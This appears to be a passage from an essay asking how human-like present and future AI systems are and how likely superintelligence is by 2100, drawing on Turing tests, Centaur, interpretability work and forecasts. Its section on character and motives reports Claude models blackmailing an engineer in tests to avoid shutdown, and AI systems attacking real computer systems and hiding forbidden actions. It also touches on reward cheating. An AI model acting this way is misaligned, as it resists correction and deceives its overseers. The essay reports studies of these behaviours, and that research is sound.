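A fair test would have a machine and a panel of leading scientists each choose fifty questions in the same field. A funder would then assign the questions at random to equally good teams, without revealing who had chosen which. After ten years, independent judges would compare the resulting discoveries. A quicker test would be to train a model only on papers published before, say, 2005, and ask it which questions would turn out to matter most. If it chose better than the grant committees of that year, research judgment would not require a human mind.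 If models repeatedly failed to choose well, but could answer the questions very well once somebody had posed them, that would be evidence that it does.

Ethical judgment is the hardest of the three to test, but part of Vinding's argument that wisdom about suffering requires experience could be tested. Developers could remove every first-hand account of one illness from a model's training text, leaving only the medical facts, and then ask the model how bad that illness is compared with others. They would check its answers against those of people who had suffered from the illnesses. They would also ask a second group of people, who had read the same material and had known other kinds of pain but none of these illnesses. If the model's answers were as accurate as the second group's, that group's own experience of pain would seem to add nothing to such judgments. If the model did much worse,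 however capable it was at other things, Vinding's view would gain real support.

Knowing how bad something is doesn't settle what to do about it. To test whether a machine can give good advice on what to do, people facing hard choices, such as whether to move a parent into a nursing home, could get advice from either a machine or a respected human adviser without knowing which. They would judge the advice several years later, because a persuasive adviser can easily seem wise at first. If the machine's advice held up better across many kinds of decision, giving good moral advice would not require a human mind. Someone who thinks that moral truth could differ from anything people would endorse, even after years of reflection, might not accept this result, but she would have just as much trouble showing that the human advisers were wise.

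## How human-like present AI systems are

If developers reach superintelligence by improving current AI systems, how human-like those systems are gives some indication of how human-like superintelligence would be. Their pattern of abilities clearly differs from ours, since the same model can prove a new theorem but fall short at ordinary office work. Their outward behaviour, inner processes and motives are harder to judge, and each needs its own evidence.

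### Passing for a person

In a standard Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time (Jones and Bergen, 2025, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*). The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They played 1,023 games of up to five minutes each, and in every game the judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time.

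GPT-4.5's 73% score depended on detailed instructions. Jones and Bergen told it to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, mostly replies in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much about the world. Software delayed each message to imitate typing. When the instructions gave the model background information but no character to play, judges picked it as the human only 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, slightly more often than the language model GPT-4o. Some judges picked ELIZA because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI.

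Judges made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the more reliable signs of a human was not knowing something that any AI would know, so a model has to hide some of its abilities to pass. Turing's imaginary machine would have had to hide its skill at arithmetic for the same reason. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, not intelligence.

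An earlier experiment was easier for the machine, because each judge talked to only one partner and had nobody to compare it with. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, found that judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and real people for people 67% of the time. A year later, judges who compared GPT-4.5 directly with real people picked it as the human more often. But they had only five minutes of small talk to go on. The most accurate judges in 2025 said something strange to see how their partners would react, or typed commands meant to make a model stop imitating a person, so experts with an hour might still tell the difference.

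### Predicting people's choices

A stricter test of outward likeness is whether a model makes the same choices as people, mistakes included. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a model called Centaur to do this. They further trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than ten million choices. In a typical experiment, a person repeatedly chooses between two slot machines without knowing which pays better.

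Binz and colleagues left a tenth of the participants out of Centaur's training data and tested it on them. Given everything a participant had done so far, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice she actually made next. The figure was 56% for the original Llama and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. (These are geometric means calculated from the paper's reported scores.) Centaur still predicted people well when the experimenters changed a story about spaceships to one about magic carpets, or added a third slot machine. In some economic games it correctly predicted 64% of people's moves but only 35% of an artificial player's, and human participants had done much the same when making these predictions.

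But predicting the next choice is easier than behaving like a person. Someone who always forecasts that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's will usually be right, but if you asked her to invent a year's weather by this rule, she would give you 365 identical days. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, therefore let Centaur make all its own choices in three tasks:

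- **A reversal.** One slot machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 turns they swap. People notice and change machines within several turns. Centaur changed only weakly, and in some runs it stayed with the same machine to the end. The original Llama was worse at prediction but changed over in a more human way.
- **A longer horizon.** People try the less promising machine more often if they have many turns left to use what they learn. Centaur showed no such effect, although Binz and colleagues had found that it explored about as much as people do in this task.
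- **Card sorting.** The player has to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards, which then changes without warning. Centaur's training had not included this task, and it made far more errors than people.

Other critics suspected that Centaur ignored the experiments and continued the pattern in each person's earlier choices. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) tested this by training fourteen smaller models on the same records and then removing parts of the text. Without the text showing what participants had seen and what their choices had led to, the models lost about three-quarters of what they had learned and did worse than guessing. So the models had been using the content of the experiments. Oh and Gobet also found that a model with 0.6 billion adjustable connections could match Centaur, which has 70 billion, at predicting how new participants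 would behave in familiar experiments. Larger models were clearly better only when the experiments were new.

A further objection would apply even if Centaur's predictions were perfect. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur processes a story about somebody else's experiment and predicts how the story continues, but never takes part in an experiment itself. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and points out that the same method could model data unrelated to people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur's defenders infer human-likeness from matching outputs without justifying the inference.

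These critics are right that matching outputs doesn't establish matching processes, but a model can be useful even if its processes differ from ours. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur's simulated choices to find theories of decision-making that also held for people. The task suited Centaur because it was close to Centaur's training and each choice was independent of the last. Centaur is a poor guide to other language models, because Binz and colleagues trained it specifically to imitate people. It is evidence that developers can make a model behave considerably more like people if they try, but that even then it may not do so when it acts on its own.

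### How a language model adds two numbers

To find out whether a model gets its answers as we do, researchers have to look inside it. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, in its online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. They broke the model's activity down into "features", patterns that each respond to something recognisable, and traced how some features activate others. When the model adds 36 and 59, two processes run in parallel:

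- **Rough size.** Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The two results together give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, the method taught in schools. They think the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, and separately learned to do sums as training adjusted its connections.

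The method is partly human-like, since many people also know by heart that 6 and 9 make 15. People can also be wrong about how they do things. Most cyclists say they turn left by turning the handlebars left, although they first steer slightly to the right. The model's mistake matters more for the question of consciousness, because a model that describes its arithmetic in borrowed human terms may describe its feelings the same way. Its claim to have experiences is therefore weak evidence that it does.

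The last-digit feature also works outside arithmetic. In one text, the model has to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began around 1960. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 helps the model predict 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two 9s, the prediction changed to 1998. A person might work out the year this way if she had to, but hardly anyone does while reading a bibliography.

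In *a geometric calculator*, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI, describes a model that adds by another method that no school teaches. The model solves several small remainder problems at once. To add 6 and 8, it computes that the sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5, and 4 when divided by 10, and combines these with further remainders to identify 14.

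On other tasks, the inner steps look much more like human thinking. Anthropic's researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had pain in her upper abdomen, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests. When they asked which other symptom a doctor should check for, the model suggested disturbed vision. The description had activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that nobody had mentioned, and for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested loss of appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis.

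A doctor would reason in roughly this way. The researchers warn that this is one simple case, and that in other cases they found the model relying on many rules of thumb at once, some of them medically doubtful. But the contrast with addition makes sense, because there are many good ways to add, whereas any mind would find it hard to predict disturbed vision from those symptoms without first inferring the disease. A superintelligence might therefore think as we do about problems that can be solved well in only one way, and differently about others.

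### Comparing models with brains

Researchers have also compared activity inside models with brain activity. Binz and colleagues used Centaur's internal activity to predict brain scans of people making choices or reading sentences. The predictions were better than those from the original Llama, even though Centaur had not been trained on brain data.

A model's activity can help predict brain activity even if the two work differently, so successful prediction is weaker evidence of likeness than it sounds. For example, a brain and a model may both keep track of whether the last choice won a reward, and then the activity of one will help predict the activity of the other. To show a deeper match, researchers would need cases in which two methods of solving a task predict different brain activity, and the model's method predicts the activity they observe.

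Oh and Gobet cite a 2025 study which found that, among models trained only to predict text, larger ones match brain responses better. Versions with further training in following instructions are far more useful to talk to, but they matched brain responses no better than plain versions of the same size.

There is better evidence that models form general concepts. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used much the same features for smallness and for opposites in all three languages, along with separate features for the language of the answer. The overlap between languages was greater than in a smaller model, which is what one would expect if larger models converge on shared representations. But English also served as a kind of default. Nothing in the world favours English, so this default must come from the model's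 training text.

### How much language a child hears

Children learn to talk from far less language than models do. A child hears very roughly two to seven million words a year, so by the age of thirteen she has heard fewer than 100 million. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. At seven million words a year, a child would need more than 1.5 million years to hear that many.

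The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. A child also sees and touches the things people talk about, can ask questions, and has a head start from evolution. The model also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages, as well as how to talk. Even so, a difference of more than a hundred thousand times makes it very unlikely that the two learn in the same way.

Developers have the 11 trillion words, so needing that many matters little for language. It would be a more serious handicap in fields with few examples, such as the treatment of a very rare disease. A person judging such a case would draw on her knowledge of other diseases. A model can do that too, so how serious the handicap is depends on how well the model's general knowledge carries over to such cases.

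### Character and motives

Researchers can't observe a model's motives directly, so they create situations in which a bad motive would affect its behavior. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this happens mostly because the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as science fiction typically would, although the behavior looks like a human wish to go on living. As evidence, the paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

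Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average. Kutasov and colleagues first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a very similar temptation, but that reduced the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text of this kind.

They then trained the model to give thoughtful advice to people facing dilemmas, rather than putting the model itself in a dilemma. This also reduced the rate to about 1%, with a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

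Kutasov and colleagues wrote about 12,000 stories in which an AI shows good "mental health", for example by setting boundaries and not being too hard on itself. They did this because they thought a model's knowledge of characters is "heavily informed by human psychology". The stories helped, although the researchers admit that any stories about kind AIs might have done the same.

These results support the view that training picks out a human-like character whose traits are linked. Otherwise, it would be surprising that teaching a model to give good advice also stops it from blackmailing people. But the character may not go very deep. Kutasov and colleagues got different answers when they asked a model what Claude thinks and what the model itself thinks, much as an actor would give different answers about Hamlet's opinions and her own. The answers still differed for the later model Claude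 Opus 4.5.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gave a less hopeful account of Anthropic's experience. He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also wrote that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues had also found that training directly on the test scenarios didn't improve the model's behaviour in general. These models are often less predictable than a person with a settled character, although people are inconsistent too, and many who are honest with their friends are dishonest about their taxes.

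A model's character may also come from another model. Developers often train a new model on example answers written by an existing one, the "teacher". Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini with some odd traits, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in the same kind of test. Both traits disappeared when a different teacher wrote the answers to certain small sets of questions, but not when those questions were simply left out of the training. The new model had evidently picked up the traits from its teacher's answers in general, including answers with no visible trace of them. Each model trained this way is one step further from the human writing that the first one imitated.

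### Whether more capable systems become less human-like

Greater ability seems to make models more like us in some respects. Larger models that only predict text match brain activity better than smaller ones, and Oh and Gobet's larger models were better at predicting people's behavior in unfamiliar experiments. When not told to play a character, GPT-4.5 passed for a person 36% of the time and the older GPT-4o 21%, though neither did significantly better than ELIZA.

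The training that follows text prediction seems to make models match human behaviour less well. Oh and Gobet cite a 2026 study by Binz and others that found this effect regardless of the models' size or developer. Something similar happened in Go, where DeepMind's self-taught network played better than the one trained on human games but was worse at predicting human experts' moves.

Models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Developers have trained them to write out their reasoning before they answer, in words that people can mostly follow, but Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without this step. People also solve problems without words, so this doesn't in itself make a model less human-like. But the written reasoning was the part that most resembled human thinking, and the example of addition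 suggests that the unwritten part may be quite different.

Nobody has yet separated the effect of greater ability on how human-like AI systems are from the effect of the training that produces it. Developers could start with copies of one model that has learned only to predict text, then train some on more human work and others by reinforcement learning. Whenever the two groups reached the same scores on hard problems, developers could compare the choices they make when left to themselves, the methods they use internally, and their behavior in unfamiliar situations. If the reinforcement-learning copies were less human-like at equal ability, the training method would be responsible. If both groups became less human-like by the same amount, ability itself would be the likelier cause. The comparison would stop working somewhat above human level, because the copies trained on human work would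 probably stop improving there. After that, researchers could only observe whether the reinforcement-learning copies continued to become less human-like or stabilized.

Models' motives need a harsher test. Kutasov and colleagues found that the good effects of their documents and stories lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning rewarded good behaviour, and they say their methods might not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Developers could train a model with a well-established honest character on thousands of tasks where cheating scores higher, then see whether it was still honest about everything else.

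## What human-likeness changes in the odds of superintelligence by 2100

Someone can find an objection about human features fairly convincing and still think superintelligence likely, because the objection works only if the requirement claim and the impossibility claim are both true. Three numbers are enough to work out how much it lowers the probability:

- **r** is the chance that a superintelligence must have the feature.
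- **q** is the chance that machines can have the feature this century, early enough to leave time for the remaining steps.
- **s** is the chance of superintelligence by 2100 if nothing of this kind stands in the way.

The feature is no obstacle if a superintelligence doesn't need it, which has probability 1 − r. It is also no obstacle if a superintelligence needs it and machines can have it, which has probability r × q. The chance of superintelligence by 2100 is therefore:

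P = s × [(1 − r) + r × q]

If s is 0.7, a mild sceptic who puts r at 0.3 and q at 0.2 gets 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.06), or about 0.53. A convinced objector who uses the same s but puts r at 0.9 and q at 0.05 gets 0.7 × (0.1 + 0.045), or about 0.10. The difference comes entirely from r and q. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| | r | q | P if s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild sceptic | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.53 |
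| Confident that the feature is required, undecided about machines | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Undecided about the requirement, confident that machines can't have it | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Convinced objector | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Nearly certain of both premises | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Confidence in only one of the two premises roughly halves the probability of superintelligence by 2100. Even a convinced objector is left with a one in ten chance, which is high enough to take into account. An objector has to be close to certain of both premises to conclude that superintelligence is implausible this century.

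It is hard to find a feature that justifies such certainty. If understanding means competence, r is close to 1, but q is also high because machines already have a good deal of it. If it means a felt grasp of meaning, q may be low, but r is low too. Penrose's quantum process and Landgrebe and Smith's complex systems would have a high r and a low q if the arguments for them held, but both arguments have serious gaps.

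Several weak objections might add up to a strong one. Four independent objections, each with an r of 0.3 and a q of 0.2, would reduce P to 0.7 × 0.76⁴, or about 0.23. But the objections aren't independent. A single unconscious, bodiless machine that outperformed everyone would refute several requirement claims at once, so someone who doubts one of them has some reason to doubt the others. The combined effect is therefore probably smaller than calculated here.

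### The brain as a measure of computing power

Some forecasts of human-level AI are based on the human brain, though not always because the forecasters expect AI to work like one. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that human-level AI would arrive by 2030. According to Chalmers, Kurzweil based this date on an estimate of when people could emulate a whole brain, and most neuroscientists thought the estimate too optimistic. The neuroscientists were probably right, since emulation still seems decades away. If human-level AI does arrive by 2030, it will probably not be through emulation.

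In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power it would take to match the brain. One of his methods was to count the signals passing through the brain's synapses. There are about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on a signal once every one to ten seconds. A computer might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, which gives a total of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Carlsmith thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, which might be very hard to create. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the low precision neural networks use.

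His colleague Ajeya Cotra used such estimates in the same year to forecast when developers could afford to *train* "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She called her reference points biological anchors. A low one was the computation a brain does while a person grows up, about 10^24 operations (10^15 a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years). The highest was all the computation that nervous systems did during evolution, about 10^41 operations. Her estimates for training a neural network that uses about as much computing power as a brain fell between these extremes. She then projected how fast prices would fall, algorithms would improve and budgets would grow, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

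The low anchor turned out to be too low. Meta used nearly 4 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, about forty times as many as a brain performs while growing up, and the result could not do most of what an adult can. But Cotra soon came to think her median date was too late, and in 2022 she moved it up to about 2040. By November 2026, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she was discussing a naive extrapolation in which superintelligence would arrive within a year.

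These forecasts don't require AI to work like a human mind. Forecasters treat the brain as proof that a certain amount of computation is enough for one design, and hope that other designs will need a broadly similar amount. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that this hope has little basis, because a machine that works differently from the brain will use computation differently. Measurements of the brain are therefore less useful for predicting when AI will arrive the less it resembles the brain.

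### Surveys about tasks

Surveys of AI researchers avoid this problem because their questions are about what machines will be able to do. Katja Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in serving on a jury. The question doesn't mention brains, experience or ways of thinking. A machine that met this standard would be well on the way to meeting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

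*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) reports that the median respondent in the 2016 survey gave a 50% chance of this within about forty years and a 90% chance within a hundred. In a 2023 round with 2,778 researchers, the median date for a 50% chance was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 round.

The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The two answers therefore can't both reflect one settled view among the researchers. The surveys are decent evidence that experts take human-level AI this century seriously, but poor evidence about which decade it will arrive in. They also predate the AI proofs of 2026.

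A survey answer already includes any doubts the respondent has about consciousness or understanding, so it is closer to P than to s. Multiplying it by the bracket in the formula would count those doubts twice. If a researcher gives a 50% chance and shares the mild sceptic's r and q, her s must be 0.5 ÷ 0.76, or about 0.66.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Recent forecasters rely mainly on how fast AI is improving and the share of AI development now done by AI. Much of the discussion is about METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026)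 reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. In a separate study, Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures of ability from around the time developers introduced models that reason before answering, but no acceleration on a fourth. Still, some well-informed people had expected less than METR found. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.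 ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems.)

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than a doubling of researchers' work. Cotra reasons as follows:

1. A model's ability depends on how much computation goes into training it and on how efficiently the algorithms use that computation. If training computation grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
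2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore increase by the square of two to three, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour all the time. After several months, the increase might have to be about tenfold.

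Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold speed-up. She assumes in her calculation that ideas get harder to find, and AI has evidently added enough labour to outweigh this effect so far.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the same month. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics impressed him, and he thinks present systems are even better suited to AI research. Mathematicians want ideas that help them understand, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a change improves a model, which they can often measure.

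In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel says that present AI systems are still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. But he expects systems with a narrow skill at AI research to produce systems with much broader skills. This resembles Chalmers's argument that an ability need only correlate with the ability to *create* systems that have other abilities. If Patel is right, uneven ability may not delay superintelligence much.

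One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, replied that defining what to measure is most of the work of making AGI. Patel suggested measures such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, or how quickly one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These are good tests, but it took a person to think of them. If choosing what to aim for continues to need human judgment, that will limit how fast AI can improve itself.

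Two weeks later, Patel brought together Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave a roughly 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that makes AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving AI very quickly with a roughly fixed stock of chips and data. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is closer to Kokotajlo. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view that, without a slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

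In 2010, Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Erdil, who is cautious by the standards of this debate, now gives even odds of full automation by 2040. Full automation is at least as hard to achieve as human-level AI, so someone with Erdil's forecast should put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 well above Chalmers's figure.

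These forecasters are not a random sample of experts, since people who expect rapid progress are more likely to spend years studying it. But superintelligence could arrive by 2100 even if all their dates are wrong. If full automation came forty years later than Erdil's median, it would still come in 2080. The forecasters also don't assume that AI is conscious or thinks as we do. A claim that superintelligence requires some human-like trait counts against their forecasts only if it implies that machines' performance will stop improving at some point, and anyone who makes that objection should say where.

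### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a doubt that doesn't depend on human-likeness. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he denies that they would then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than us. In the formula, his argument lowers s and doesn't change r or q.

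Thorstad first disputes Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that smarter machines would be proportionately better designers. Chalmers supported it with the example of Turing, who he said was only somewhat better at design than the average person but helped produce the computer, while the average person produced nothing comparable. Thorstad answers that this example comes from the very beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the thesis would hold through a long series of improvements. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. The example is therefore about design ability, and Turing may have been far better at design than the average person.

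If the thesis fails, self-improvement may run out quickly. In Chalmers's illustration, the first gain is 10%, each later gain is half the one before, and the total gain never exceeds about 21%. But the result depends heavily on the size of the first gain and how quickly gains shrink. If each gain is instead nine-tenths of the one before, a series that starts at 10% levels off at about 2.65 times the original level, and one that starts at 50% levels off at about 87 times. Growth will slow if returns diminish, but we can't infer from this alone whether it will slow before or after machines are far beyond us.

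Thorstad has several reasons to expect returns to diminish:

- **Harder ideas.** He compares research to fishing in a pond where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it led to less than one.
- **Bottlenecks.** The slowest steps limit the whole process, and some, such as building chip factories and generating electricity, are hard to hurry.
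- **Physical limits.** The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing in more of them creates problems with heat.
- **Poor returns on computing power.** In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance.

The last of these is weaker than it looks, at least for games. Chess ratings use a scale on which every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Whether progress in chess counts as linear or exponential depends on the scale, and the same may be true of intelligence.

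Thorstad is more convincing about Bostrom's argument for an explosion. Bostrom says intelligence grows at a rate equal to the quality-weighted effort put into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. If effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. To get faster growth, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its original level after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. He bases this assumption on the rapid improvement of computers, which he assumes took roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept up the pace only by spending far more on it.

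Accelerating trends have also misled people before. A 1960 model of world population growth predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026.

METR's findings don't settle the matter. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Thorstad's reply to the example of Turing would apply even to a perfectly measured year of acceleration, because a year covers only a short stretch of the curve. Still, an intelligence explosion is less far-fetched than it was when he published his paper, because AI now speeds up the research that produces better AI.

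### Superintelligence without an explosion

Even if Thorstad is right and there is no intelligence explosion, machines have more than seventy years before 2100 to get far ahead of us. He calculates that machines would take almost 350 years to become a thousand times more intelligent if they improved by 2% a year, but only twenty if their intelligence doubled every two years. Suppose they reach human level in 2040 and then improve at a rate between these, but too slow to count as an explosion. At 5% a year, on some scale where that makes sense, they would reach nearly 19 times human level by 2100. At 10% a year, they would reach about 300 times human level.

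Machines can meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence without being thousands of times better than us. It doesn't matter whether they take a weekend or half a century to meet it, and they don't have to make all the improvements themselves, since people can keep improving them.

Thorstad's own example of computer chips shows how much progress is possible even as ideas get harder to find. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times. This happened because the industry put in more effort as the work got harder. Thorstad rightly says that computers didn't become 33 million times more intelligent. But if the effort going into AI keeps growing, through more money, more chips and more AI systems doing AI research, falling productivity doesn't by itself mean that progress will stop.

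A rough calculation shows how much Thorstad's doubts should affect s. Let e be the chance of an intelligence explosion by 2100, and g the chance of reaching superintelligence by steady progress if there is no explosion. Then s = e + (1 − e) × g. If g is 0.6, someone who puts e at 0.5 gets an s of 0.8. If Thorstad persuades her to lower e to 0.1, her s falls only to 0.64. To lower s much further, she would also need a reason to lower g, such as a limit that stops progress near human level for the rest of the century. Thorstad's arguments make slower growth likely, but they don't show that progress will stop at any particular level.

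Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to superintelligence was that people or machines would choose not to build anything more intelligent. Christiano now wants a pause in work on better algorithms for the most advanced AI until safety research catches up. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might prevent such AI, they agreed that it wouldn't, because a foreign power might then build it first.
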